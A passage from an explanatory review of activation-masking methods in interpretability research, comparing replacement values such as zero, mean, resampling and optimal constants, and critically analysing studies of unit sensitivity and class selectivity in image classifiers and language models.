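With $q = 0.9$ the mask covers the most sensitive tenth of a layer's activations, and with $q = 0.5$ it covers half. Kharyuk and colleagues used five quantiles from 0.5 to 0.9 and set $\alpha$ to 0, 0.5 or 1.5. They masked only convolutional layers and did not mask the last layer because it makes the final prediction.

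A mask removes information only when $\alpha = 0$. If it halves an activation, for example, doubling the result restores the original value. The next layer does not make this correction, though, so changing an activation's scale can be as disruptive as setting it to zero.

### Constants and borrowed values

Other masks discard the activation and substitute another value. Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on the current input $x$, $X$ and $X'$ are inputs drawn at random, and $\tilde{x}$ is an input paired with $x$ but with a different correct answer.

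| Replacement | Formula | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a' = 0$ | Nothing |
| Mean | $a' = E[a(X)]$ | The unit's average level |
| Resampling | $a' = a(X')$ | The unit's usual spread of values, with no link to $x$ |
| Counterfactual | $a' = a(\tilde{x})$ | Whatever $x$ and its partner have in common |
| Optimal constant | $a' = a^*$ | A fixed level, chosen to do the least damage |

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explain the difference between zeroing an activation and replacing it with its mean by splitting the activation into an average and a deviation, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zeroing removes both parts, while replacing the activation with its mean removes only $\delta(x)$, the part that depends on the input.

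A unit's mean activation depends on the inputs it is averaged over, and the wrong inputs can hide what the unit does. The earlier unit has a mean of 2 on ladybirds and 0.5 on everything else. If a researcher tests accuracy on ladybirds and computes the mean from the same ladybird pictures, the mask sets the unit to 2, which is close to its usual value on those pictures. The unit will then look unnecessary even if it is the network's only evidence of ladybirds. If the researcher averages over all classes instead, the mean is close to 0.5, and the mask removes that evidence.

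Counterfactual replacement is more selective. As in activation patching, it replaces a unit's activation with the one the unit has on a paired input. If the input is "The keys on the table" and its pair is "The key on the table", a neuron that responds to furniture would hardly change, while a neuron that responds to the plural would switch to its singular value. The method depends on having good pairs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that researchers have to design new pairs for each task, that some tasks may not allow any, and that the replacement activation can still carry useful information about the original input.

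One can also blend the two activations. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use

$$a' = \alpha\, a(x) + (1-\alpha)\, a(\tilde{x})$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If a unit's activation is 6 on the input and 4 on its partner, then $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 5, a perfectly ordinary value for the unit. Halving the activation would give 3.

### Damage from unnatural activations

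Suppose a unit's activation takes all values between 4 and 6 equally often, with a mean of 5. It feeds a single unit in the next layer, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 3)$, meaning $a - 3$ with any negative result replaced by zero. Normally the second unit's activation lies between 1 and 3. The last column of the table below gives the damage, measured as the average squared change in that activation.

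| Mask on the first unit | Its activation | Next unit's activation | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 6 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 4.33 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 2 to 3 | 0 | 4.33 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 6 to 9 | 3 to 6 | 6.33 |
| Set to the mean | 5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Take from a random input | 4 to 6 | 1 to 3 | 0.67 |

Setting the unit to zero or to its mean removes all of its information about the input. Zeroing does 13 times as much damage, though, because it drives the next unit to 0, a value that unit never normally takes. Later layers would then have to work with an activation they never received in training. Halving the first unit's activation has the same effect, although it removes no information from that unit. Amplifying the activation does the most damage.

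Taking the replacement value from a random input does twice as much damage as using the mean, even though the unit naturally produces every such value. If the borrowed value is 6 and the image should have given 4, the error is 2, while the mean is never wrong by more than 1.

Li and Janson call the two sources of damage deletion, the loss of information about the current input, and spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing can work in two ways. If a mask replaces a colour unit's activation on a photograph of a robin with its activation on a greenfinch, the network may simply answer "greenfinch". Or the green plumage may conflict with the robin's outline, which other units still encode correctly. The later layers then receive a combination that no training picture ever produced, and their output is unpredictable.

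Because of this second kind of spoofing, replacement activations need to be natural in combination as well as individually. If a mask covers fifty units and takes each activation from a different random image, every value is ordinary but the combination may be very unusual. Taking all fifty from the same image keeps them consistent with each other, though they may still conflict with the units outside the mask.

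### The least damaging constant

To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E\bigl[L\bigl(M_a(X),\, M(X)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact network's output, $M_a(X)$ is its output with the activation fixed at $a$, and $L$ is a loss that measures how far apart the two are. $L$ does not use the correct answers. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

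No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average than the best constant, $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss with the constant $a$, so that $a^*$ minimises $g$. If the replacement is a random value $A$, drawn independently of the input, its expected loss $E[g(A)]$ is an average of values of $g$, so it cannot be lower than $g(a^*)$. Zeroing, the mean and resampling all delete the same information, so any additional damage they do must come from the inserted value.

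In the example above, the best constant is the mean, but this is no longer true if the next unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 5)$, which is inactive for half of all inputs and averages 0.25. Fixing $a$ at its mean of 5 keeps this unit at 0 for every input, as zeroing $a$ does, and the average squared change in its output is 0.17. The best constant is now 5.25, which reduces that change to 0.10.

Li and Janson tested the method on the language model GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They masked whole feed-forward layers and attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. So at least about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical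 component came from the zero itself.

Compared with counterfactual replacement, which swapped in the activation from a sentence with different names, the figure was 88.9%. The two methods also ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation with the counterfactual ranking was only 0.59 for zeroing and 0.83 for replacement with the mean. So the choice of replacement affects both which components seem important and how important they seem.

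The optimal constant has the same weakness as the mean when the test inputs are too similar. If it were fitted only on ladybird pictures, it would end up near whatever value makes the network output "ladybird". It also requires a separate optimisation for each set of masked units, whereas zeroing requires none.

### Does the choice change the results?

Evidence from image classifiers supports the opposite conclusion to Li and Janson's. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues masked growing numbers of feature maps in an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting every position to its mean, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

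A likely explanation is that zero is a common activation in such networks, because their nonlinear function turns every negative number into zero. For example, a unit might be at 0 on nine images out of ten and at 10 on the tenth. Zeroing it changes nothing on most images, whereas replacing it with its mean sets it to 1, a value it never takes, on every image. When a mask does this to hundreds of such units, the network receives weak signals of all their features at once. The output of an attention head can be negative, and its average over many inputs may be far from zero, which makes it more like the unit that ranges from 4 to 6.

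Sometimes it makes little difference whether a mask uses zero or the mean. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, masked five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their effect on mathematics. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 percentage points, and using the mean lowered it by 36.3. On a test of plain arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. The average over four general tests fell by 1.0 point with either method. The gaps between the two methods are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Bair and colleagues had also found the heads by zeroing random groups, which if anything biased the selection towards heads that do more damage when zeroed. For these heads, the damage to mathematics therefore can't be explained by zero being an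 unnatural value.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared three replacements in a small language model with 46,080 components, counting feed-forward neurons and the individual channels of attention heads. For each prediction, Oskin identified a circuit, a small set of components that seemed responsible for it, and compared the replacements in two opposite tests. One test masked only the circuit, and the other masked everything else at that position in the text.

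| | Zero | Mean | Another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit masked: predictions that changed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Only the circuit kept: predictions that survived | 33% | 5% | 3% |

When the mask covers only the circuit, the three replacements give results within seven points of each other. With any of them, a component that pushed strongly towards the predicted word no longer does so. But when the mask covers everything except the circuit, the circuit appears to work passably with zeros and hardly at all with the other two replacements.

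Setting activations outside the circuit to zero makes the circuit look better than it is here. Most components in this model push the output away from the predicted word, and their combined push is typically twenty times as large as the net push towards it. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes this opposition, so the word can score higher than in the intact model. In a related test, 12% of predictions stayed the same even when Oskin kept no components at that position.

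Small circuits can also be found without zeroing. Oskin also replaced the masked components with an estimate of their routine output, computed from the state that each layer receives. A search for sets that could still produce the predicted word found a median of 18 components with these estimates and 16 with zeros. But the search could pick a new set for each type of replacement, so the similar sizes don't show that a circuit found with zeros would also work with the estimates.

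Replacing activations with zeros can harm performance more than replacing them with means. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more components had to be kept to preserve a model's performance when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their means. That study masked whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, while Oskin masked single neurons and channels. Zeroing a whole layer removes its steady output, which may hurt performance more than removing the layer's opposition helps.

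Zeroing many components can also distort the measurement. Language models typically divide the final sum of all components' outputs by its overall size before they compute a score for each word. Removing components makes the sum smaller, so the division inflates all the scores together. The predicted word's score may rise even as the prediction gets weaker. Oskin therefore measures the gap between the predicted word's score and its closest rival's, which stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount.

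### Choosing a replacement to fit the question

Zeroing a unit shows what happens when the unit is missing altogether, including its steady output. It is the closest match to a brain lesion, since a dead neuron sends no signals, and engineers need to know its effect before deleting a unit permanently. Park and colleagues chose zeroing for this reason, and they treat a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the unit when the alternative is removing it completely.

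They also had a practical reason, which came from a pilot test on competition mathematics. They replaced two groups of five attention heads with their means, one group linked to step-by-step reasoning and the other to an earlier version of the model. Both masks lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the groups. But a replacement that separates two groups more clearly is not necessarily more accurate. When Park and colleagues zeroed a group of heads linked to trivia questions, the model's scores on all four reasoning tests fell to zero. This could mean that reasoning depends on those heads, or that zeroing them disrupted the later layers. Repeating the test with the mean would help show which.

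Replacing a unit's activation with its mean tests whether the network needs the unit to vary from input to input. This is usually closer to what people mean when they ask whether a unit serves, say, colour vision, because a constant signal cannot distinguish colours. Resampling is a harsher test of the same thing, because it supplies values that are plausible but often wrong. The drop in performance with the optimal constant is the least the network can lose when it gets no information from the unit.

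Counterfactual replacement is the narrowest test, since it checks whether the unit carries the difference between two particular inputs. It also lets researchers predict the effect more specifically than the other methods do. If a neuron carries the difference between "key" and "keys", replacing its activation for "keys" with its activation for "key" should make the model more likely to say "is" instead of "are", not just more likely to make mistakes. Damping and amplifying test how strongly the model's predictions depend on the size of the signal.

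Suppose that zeroing the hue unit in the bird classifier lowers accuracy on the colour species from 90% to 60% and does not affect the shape species, but that setting the unit to its mean leaves both groups at 89%. The network then needs the unit's steady level to recognise the colour species, but makes almost no use of the unit's information about hue. If setting the unit to its mean also lowers accuracy on the colour species to 60%, the choice of zero did not cause the drop. Using more than one replacement, as Han and colleagues did in their study of 46 tasks, is an easy way to find out which case applies.

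## What did masking by sensitivity to image changes show?

Kharyuk and colleagues found some evidence that masking the activations most sensitive to an image change specifically affects how a network handles that change. The evidence is better for AlexNet and VGG11 than for ResNet18, and better for blurring, erasing, removing colour and shifting the hue than for most other changes. It comes from two tests, one comparing a network's accuracy under many different masks and the other comparing the classes it predicts with the classes whose scores are most sensitive. The most striking result, that AlexNet often predicts screens and televisions, may have little to do with the masks.

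### The networks and the image changes

All three networks belong to an older generation. AlexNet dates from 2012, and VGG11 and ResNet18 from a few years later. ResNet18 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, so that later layers can reuse earlier activations. Kharyuk and colleagues first measured how each image change, applied by itself, affected top-1 accuracy on the validation images:

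| Image change | Range | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56.3% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| Erasing a rectangle | 2% to 33% of the picture | 39.7% | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| Sharpening | fixed factor of 1.5 | 55.9% | 68.6% | 69.4% |
| Rolling (pixels that leave one edge return at the other) | up to a fifth of the width and height | 50.4% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| Removing colour | complete | 34.0% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
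| Blurring the whole picture | width of 0.1 to 2 pixels | 45.1% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| Brightness | factor of 0.1 to 2.5 | 49.6% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Contrast | factor of 0.01 to 3.5 | 46.3% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Saturation | factor of 0.01 to 3.5 | 47.0% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
| Hue | any shift around the colour circle | 33.9% | 51.6% | 55.3% |
| Flipping left to right | | 56.2% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Rotation | −10 to 10 degrees | 49.1% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
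| Blurring a small ellipse | half-axes of 10 to 32 pixels | 55.0% | 67.7% | 68.4% |

Shifting the hue and removing colour did the most damage in all three networks, while flipping and sharpening did almost none. ResNet18 lost the smallest share of its accuracy for nine of the twelve changes.

To score the units, the researchers split the changes in the table into two sets, the first five and the other seven. They used each set together with class, data partition and the order of the changes. Five changes can be ordered in 120 ways and seven in 5,040, and they gave every order the same probability.

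They recorded activations at eight points in AlexNet and VGG11 and at six in ResNet18, from near the input to the output. They masked five of these points in each network, all before the fully connected layers, where every neuron takes the whole previous layer as input.

### Sensitivity at different depths

The share of the units' variance explained by class grew from the first layers to the last, while the share explained by the image changes shrank. One would expect this of any working classifier, because its last layer has to give similar scores to a bright and a dark picture of the same dog.

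Some deep units nevertheless stayed sensitive to simple changes. In VGG11, erasing strongly affected one of the 512 feature maps just before the fully connected layers. A map in the third of ResNet18's four stages responded to rolling and to the blurred ellipse. In some cases, sensitivity even increased with depth.

Kharyuk and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to guess which variable a unit's map of scores was for. It did well in the first recorded layer and worse in deeper ones, although class became easier to recognise towards the output. Erasing stayed recognisable longest, even in the deepest layers they tested.

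Some of these patterns may come from geometry rather than specialisation. All positions in a feature map share the same weights, so differences in sensitivity between them must come mainly from the image input they receive. The erased rectangle always had its centre in the middle three-fifths of the picture, and the blurred ellipse never reached more than 64 pixels to either side of the middle of a 224-pixel-wide picture. Activations near the middle therefore had more opportunity to vary with these changes. The sensitivity maps did contain elliptical patches for the local blur and bars along the borders for rolling. A mask built from such a map covers certain places in many feature maps, and the units it covers need not be blur detectors.

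The scores for different colour changes also tended to be correlated. Units sensitive to the removal of colour were often sensitive to changes in saturation in the early layers and in hue in the deeper ones, though both correlations weakened towards the end of the convolutional layers. Where the scores are correlated, masks built from them cover many of the same activations, which makes it harder to separate one colour change from another by masking.

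A further experiment, on AlexNet and ResNet18 only, tested whether a layer's pattern of sensitivity is a property of the layer alone. The researchers cut the networks into segments and fed each segment the hue, saturation or brightness of the photographs, bypassing the earlier layers. An isolated segment did not resemble the same layer in the intact network more than it resembled other layers, as it should have if each layer had its own characteristic pattern. They concluded that a unit's sensitivity, and therefore its rank for a property such as hue, depends partly on the input and the preceding layers.

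### Comparing accuracy under different masks

The first masking test asks whether a mask built from one image change has a distinctive effect on pictures altered in the same way. It has four steps:

1. Choose a variable, such as hue, and build 17 masks from its scores: the two that scale every activation, and fifteen (three gains at five quantiles) that change only the top-ranked ones.
2. Measure the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs under each mask. The 17 accuracies form a profile.
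3. Alter the photographs, for example by shifting their hue, and measure the accuracy under the same 17 masks.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two profiles, which is 1 if both put the masks in the same order from most to least harmful.

Kharyuk and colleagues repeated this for every pairing of an image change with a masking variable. They reasoned that if the scores reflect real sensitivity, the profile should change most when the image change and the mask match. They therefore took a low correlation for a matching pair as confirmation of the scores.

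An invented example with five masks instead of 17 shows how the measure works. The numbers are accuracies in per cent:

| Mask | Hue masks, original pictures | Hue masks, hue-shifted pictures | Rotation masks, original pictures | Rotation masks, hue-shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the top half | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Zero the top tenth | 40 | 31 | 45 | 27 |
| Halve the top half | 30 | 27 | 35 | 20 |
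| Halve the top tenth | 52 | 30 | 54 | 33 |
| Amplify the top tenth | 50 | 25 | 52 | 31 |

Shifting the hue lowers every accuracy by 37% to 43% with the rotation masks, but the masks stay in the same order and the correlation is 1. The order changes with the hue masks, where the correlation is 0.5. For instance, amplifying the top tenth is the second mildest mask on original pictures but the second most harmful on hue-shifted ones.

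The correlation doesn't measure the size or direction of the effects. AlexNet without a mask gets about 56% of original pictures right and 34% of hue-shifted ones, so in the example, zeroing the activations most sensitive to hue lowers accuracy by 16 points on original pictures but only 3 on hue-shifted ones. Those activations would be useful in normal pictures and almost useless once the colours are wrong. The correlation could have been just as low if the mask had lowered accuracy more on the hue-shifted pictures than on the originals. That would suggest the opposite about what the activations do, so one would need the accuracies themselves to interpret a low correlation.

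Seventeen masks are also not many. (The number would be larger if the researchers masked the five points separately, but their description mentions only these settings.) For $n$ masks, with $d_j$ for the difference between mask $j$'s ranks in the two profiles, the Spearman correlation without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose the two profiles rank the masks identically, except that one mask is last in one profile and first in the other. That mask's rank differs by 16 and the ranks of the other 16 masks differ by one each, so the squared differences add up to $16^2 + 16 = 272$. With $n = 17$, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.67, so a single mask can make a pair look quite distinctive.

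The 17 masks are also not independent. The top half of a layer's activations includes the top tenth, and zeroing more activations will usually do more harm whatever the pictures look like. Much of the masks' ranking by harm is therefore fixed in advance, and a low correlation has to come from the few masks that are about equally harmful. The researchers report no margins of error for the correlations. Repeating the test on separate halves of the validation images would show how stable the correlations are.

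### Which image changes matched their masks?

Masks built from first-order Sobol indices or Shapley effects gave the clearest matches for blurring the whole picture, removing colour, erasing and shifting the hue. The results varied between networks and indices. Masks built from Shapley effects generally separated erasing well, but in AlexNet, masks built from the Sobol indices for the order of the changes altered the profile on erased pictures more than the erasing masks did. The match for blurring was poor in VGG11 when the masks came from Shapley effects.

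Without any mask, these four changes also reduce accuracy the most in AlexNet and VGG11, and they are among the top five in ResNet18. A severe image change may reorder the profile under almost any mask. Kharyuk and colleagues found that masks built from other variables also had considerable effects on pictures with any of these four changes or with altered contrast, and they suggest that predictions under these changes may be unstable. A low correlation for hue masks on hue-shifted pictures is therefore informative only if it is clearly lower than the correlations for other masks on the same pictures.

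Mild changes have the opposite problem. Flipping a picture barely affects accuracy, so the test had little chance of finding a unit that specialises in telling left from right. The profiles for flipped and original pictures were almost perfectly correlated under every mask, but this doesn't show that no such unit exists.

The blurred ellipse lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, so severity cannot explain why masks built from Sobol indices matched it selectively in AlexNet and VGG11. The masks also matched rotation. This is some of the better evidence from the first test, but the ellipse always lies near the middle of the picture, and so do the activations that vary most with it. The mask may match the blur only because both fall in the same place.

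The changes to colour were hard to tell apart. Hue masks affected the profile on hue-shifted pictures, but so did saturation masks, and hue masks also affected the profile on pictures with altered saturation. Contrast matched its own masks well in ResNet18, but in the other two networks it was confused with saturation, and with the other colour changes too when the masks came from first-order indices. Brightness was distinct from most of the other changes, but not from saturation. These results fit the correlations between the scores. They are better evidence that some activations matter for colour in general than that separate groups handle hue and saturation. Similarly, masks built from blurring affected the profile on sharpened pictures most.

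ResNet18 showed the weakest patterns. Under every mask, its correlations for pictures without colour were close to 1 with Shapley effects and low with Sobol indices, so neither method singled out particular activations. The researchers attribute the weakness partly to top-1 accuracy, which averages over all 1,000 classes, and note that ResNet18 was the most resistant of the three networks to distortion.

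When the researchers grouped the results by similarity, those from masks of the same variable tended to end up in the same group even when the image changes differed, especially in ResNet18. So the choice of mask seems to have affected the accuracies more than the image change did.

Masks built from total Sobol indices mostly failed to produce a match, except for the removal of colour and a few other cases. Kharyuk and colleagues suspect that this is because a total index includes interactions, so masks for interacting variables would cover many of the same activations. The sampling may also have made all the masks more alike. The variables specify a photograph's class and partition, but each class has many photographs. If the design compared samples that used different photographs, the differences between them would have counted towards every variable's total index.

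The researchers also describe the pattern only in words and do not compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance. Twelve image changes, three networks and three indices give 108 cases in which the matching mask could produce the lowest correlation. In the 45 cases from the first set of changes, the matching mask is one of eight, each from a different variable, and in the 63 cases from the second set it is one of ten. If the masks had no special relation to the image changes, the matching mask would still give the lowest correlation in $45/8 + 63/10 \approx 12$ of the 108 cases.

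### Comparing predictions with the most sensitive classes

The second test concerns particular classes. The last layer has one neuron for each of the 1,000 classes, and the network's answer is the class whose neuron has the highest activation. Kharyuk and colleagues ranked these neurons by their sensitivity to each image change and selected the top five for each change. They call five a rule of thumb because the scores have no obvious cut-off.

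In AlexNet, the neurons with the highest first-order indices for erasing were those for screen, television, monitor, lighter and pedestal. The screen neuron had the highest index, 0.06, so erasing by itself explained about 6% of that neuron's variance. All five objects are roughly rectangular or contain a filled rectangle, similar to the one that erasing leaves in an image.

The researchers then masked the convolutional layers and checked whether the network's predictions shifted towards these classes. In the main version of the test, they erased part of each photograph, multiplied the activations most sensitive to erasing by 1.5, and recorded the network's five highest-ranked classes. To compare the two sets of five, they used the Jaccard index, the number of classes in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

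$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two sets of five classes share $k$ classes, the index is $k/(10-k)$, so one shared class gives 0.11 and three give 0.43. The researchers averaged the index over the pictures.

To interpret the averages, one needs to know what chance would produce. The probability that two random sets of five out of 1,000 classes share exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{5}{k}\binom{995}{5-k}}{\binom{1000}{5}}$$

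This gives 97.52% for no shared class, 2.46% for one and 0.02% for two. The expected Jaccard index is therefore

$$0.0246 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 0.0002 \times \tfrac{2}{8} \approx 0.0028$$

The figure is the same even if the network predicts the same five classes for every picture, as long as the other five classes are chosen at random.

The test covered twelve image changes, three networks and five sizes of mask, so the researchers' table of results has 180 entries. The six rows below include every entry above 0.01:

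| Network and image change | Top 50% amplified | Top 40% | Top 30% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, erasing | 0.0672 | 0.0791 | 0.0883 | 0.1007 | 0.1373 |
| ResNet18, contrast | 0.0812 | 0.0834 | 0.0872 | 0.0888 | 0.0661 |
| ResNet18, hue | 0.0468 | 0.0397 | 0.0305 | 0.0310 | 0.0325 |
| ResNet18, saturation | 0.0058 | 0.0127 | 0.0188 | 0.0177 | 0.0176 |
| ResNet18, removing colour | 0.0139 | 0.0155 | 0.0092 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |
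| VGG11, saturation | 0.0126 | 0.0098 | 0.0075 | 0.0056 | 0.0049 |

For AlexNet and erasing, the overlap is 24 to 49 times the chance level. If screen, monitor and television always appeared together and the other two classes never appeared, an average of 0.137 would mean that all three were in the top five predictions for about a third of all pictures. The values for contrast in ResNet18 are also far above chance. But about half of the 180 entries are at or below 0.0028, so for most combinations the predictions did not shift noticeably towards the supposedly sensitive classes.

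The classes selected depend heavily on the choice of index. For erasing in AlexNet, Shapley effects selected rock python, magnetic compass, paperknife, maraca and ladle, none of which is on the first-order list. Each index gives 36 lists of five classes, one for every image change in every network. The two indices' lists for the same change and network share a class in only two cases, the English springer spaniel for rolling in ResNet18 and the jigsaw puzzle for contrast in VGG11. Random lists would produce an average of $36 \times 5 \times 5/1000 = 0.9$ matches across all 36 pairs. The researchers used different sampling designs for the two indices, so perfect agreement is not expected, but two matches are hardly better than chance. At least one of the rankings must be a poor guide to which classes are sensitive in general.

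Results agree better across networks when the index stays the same. By first-order indices, screen, television and monitor are among the five classes most sensitive to erasing in both ResNet18 and AlexNet. Two random lists would share three or more classes about once in 1.7 million cases. This figure overstates how unlikely the overlap is, because the three classes look so similar that a network sensitive to erasing for one will probably be sensitive for the others. Tree frog is on the first-order list for colour removal in all three networks, which is also very unlikely to happen by chance.

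Some of the other selections look more like sampling error. In VGG11, the cliff dwelling is among the five most sensitive classes for six of the twelve changes: rolling, contrast, saturation, hue, flipping and the blurred ellipse. Its first-order index for flipping is 0.16, although flipping has almost no effect on the network's accuracy. Kharyuk and colleagues find it difficult to explain why cliff dwellings should be sensitive to a small blur. VGG11 had only a quarter as many samples as the other networks, and the indices for all variables in a set reuse the same starting samples. A few extreme values for one class could therefore inflate several of its indices together.

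The explanations for individual classes are also quite flexible. The researchers say jigsaw puzzles are sensitive to contrast because it affects the visible edges of the pieces, which seems reasonable. For tree frogs, they note that the photographs are mostly green and infer that the network does not rely on colour to recognise them. They therefore explain high sensitivity by a feature's importance in one case and by its unimportance in the other. If either kind of explanation is acceptable, one can be found for almost any class on the list.

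### Did the masks cause the overlap?

An overlap far above chance shows that the sensitive classes were common predictions, but they may have been common before the masking. The test also altered the input. A photograph with a blank rectangle looks a little like a photograph of a switched-off screen, and AlexNet might well mistake it for one even with no units masked.

How the classes were selected makes this more likely. The neuron for "screen" has a high first-order index for erasing because its average activation changes when part of the picture is erased. If the activation rises, "screen" will be a more common prediction on erased pictures. The overlap would then partly measure the same thing as the index, and the network could pass the test without a mask.

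The trend across mask sizes also suggests that the masks reduced the overlap. The overlap was 0.067 when Kharyuk and colleagues amplified half of the activations at each masked point, and it rose steadily to 0.137 as they reduced that share to a tenth. A mask that covers fewer activations changes the network less, so if the trend continued down to no mask, the normal network would have an overlap of at least 0.137 on erased pictures.

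Another possible explanation for the trend is that only the top tenth of activations push the network towards screens, and amplifying the rest adds noise that hides the effect. If so, the overlap should fall again as the mask shrinks from a tenth to nothing. The two explanations imply opposite results for the unmasked network, so one more measurement could decide between them.

The main text gives no such measurement for this table, nor any results for random masks of equal size, which would show whether it matters that the mask amplifies the sensitive activations in particular. The public data record, *[ILSVRC] Data for "Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks"* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025), contains the networks, the sensitivity scores and the top five predictions from the masking runs. Its description mentions neither control, but anyone can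 run the networks without a mask on erased photographs and count how often they predict screens.

ResNet18 provides better evidence that masks can change the predictions. On pictures without colour, the overlap was 0.0155 when the mask amplified the top 40% of activations, and fell to 0.0033, close to chance, when it amplified only the top 10%. The normal network probably has an overlap near chance as well, so the larger masks seem to have pushed its predictions towards tree frog, sweatshirt, lifeboat, chain and Shetland sheepdog. VGG11 shows a similar decline for saturation. These effects are much smaller than the one for AlexNet and erasing, and amplifying any 40% of the activations might have favoured the same classes.

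A complete test would measure the overlap on original and erased pictures, with and without the mask. If erasing alone produced the screens, the overlap would be high on erased pictures with or without the mask. If the mask alone produced them, the overlap would also be high on original pictures with the mask. If the overlap were high only on erased pictures with the mask, this would support the idea that the masked activations are involved in how the network handles erased regions.

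### What counts as specialisation in this study?

Kharyuk and colleagues use the weakest sense of specialisation, "sensitivity to changes in a certain property of input data". The sensitivity maps are therefore enough to show that units differ in specialisation, and the masks serve mainly to check that the scores are meaningful. The study offers good evidence for specialisation in this sense, because units and layers respond unequally to the same image changes, and relative sensitivity shifts from image changes to class in deeper layers.

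The researchers also conclude that the specialised components are generally not isolated, because masks built from one variable also affect how the network responds to others. They attribute this to the networks, but it could also be a limitation of the masks. The masks cover between a tenth and all of the activations at each point, so they probably include many that have little to do with the chosen variable.

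They also acknowledge that the sensitivity scores are approximate, and they advise caution in interpreting the maps by eye. The second test can find only classes that the masked network predicts more often, and they say they have no method yet for finding classes that it suppresses. They think some of the class sensitivities seem correct even though the masked predictions did not support them, and they attribute the mismatch to this inability to detect suppressed classes. That may be right, but it makes the test rather one-sided, since an overlap counts in favour of the scores but a lack of overlap does not count against them.

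Their main suggestion is to replace top-1 accuracy with more specific measures, such as per-class accuracy or a table of which classes the network confuses with which. These would show whether a hue mask harms recognition only of classes that depend on colour. This may require little new work, because the data record includes the individual predictions from the masking runs.

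## Do the most sensitive or selective units matter most when masked?

The most sensitive or selective units usually don't matter most to performance across all inputs. Selective units look more important when researchers measure damage to the classes those units respond to most, and masking a group of them tends to do more harm than masking the same number of units at random. The dispute, mostly about class selectivity, began in 2018 with two studies of image classifiers that seemed to contradict each other. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced similarly mixed results in language, audio and radar models.

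### Class selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues masked units one at a time and compared each unit's class selectivity with how much masking it raised the test loss. (Loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is highest for confident wrong answers.) In a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units had hardly any effect when masked. In their CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, masking selective maps did no more harm than masking unselective ones. Results were similar when they used mutual information instead of class selectivity.

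Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that trying to understand networks by studying them could be misleading. They measured selectivity only for classes and left open whether the same holds for simpler features.

Averaging accuracy over all classes hides damage to a single class, and it can also reverse a ranking of units. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes. Unit A is essential for one class and irrelevant to the rest, while masking unit B lowers accuracy on every class by 0.2 percentage points. Masking A makes the classifier fail on a whole class but lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so B ranks as more important. In a network full of units like these, selectivity would correlate negatively with the drop in overall accuracy, even if every selective unit were essential for its own class.

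This probably doesn't fully explain the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes each. One class can therefore account for 10 points of accuracy. Its effect on the loss has no such limit, because a few very confident mistakes can raise the loss a lot.

However, the effect is easy to see even with ten classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes an MNIST network with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Silencing one of these neurons lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, with losses of more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Silencing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. About 11% of the test images show a 1, so silencing a neuron that mattered only for that digit could not lower overall accuracy by much more than 11 points. Four of the 20 neurons had little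 effect on any digit when silenced.

### Accuracy class by class

Zhou and colleagues replied to Morcos and colleagues by measuring accuracy separately for each class. Removing the unit for beds, for example, lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. Summed over the 365 classes, that is about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

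In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places, more than half of the units, when masked individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. None lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

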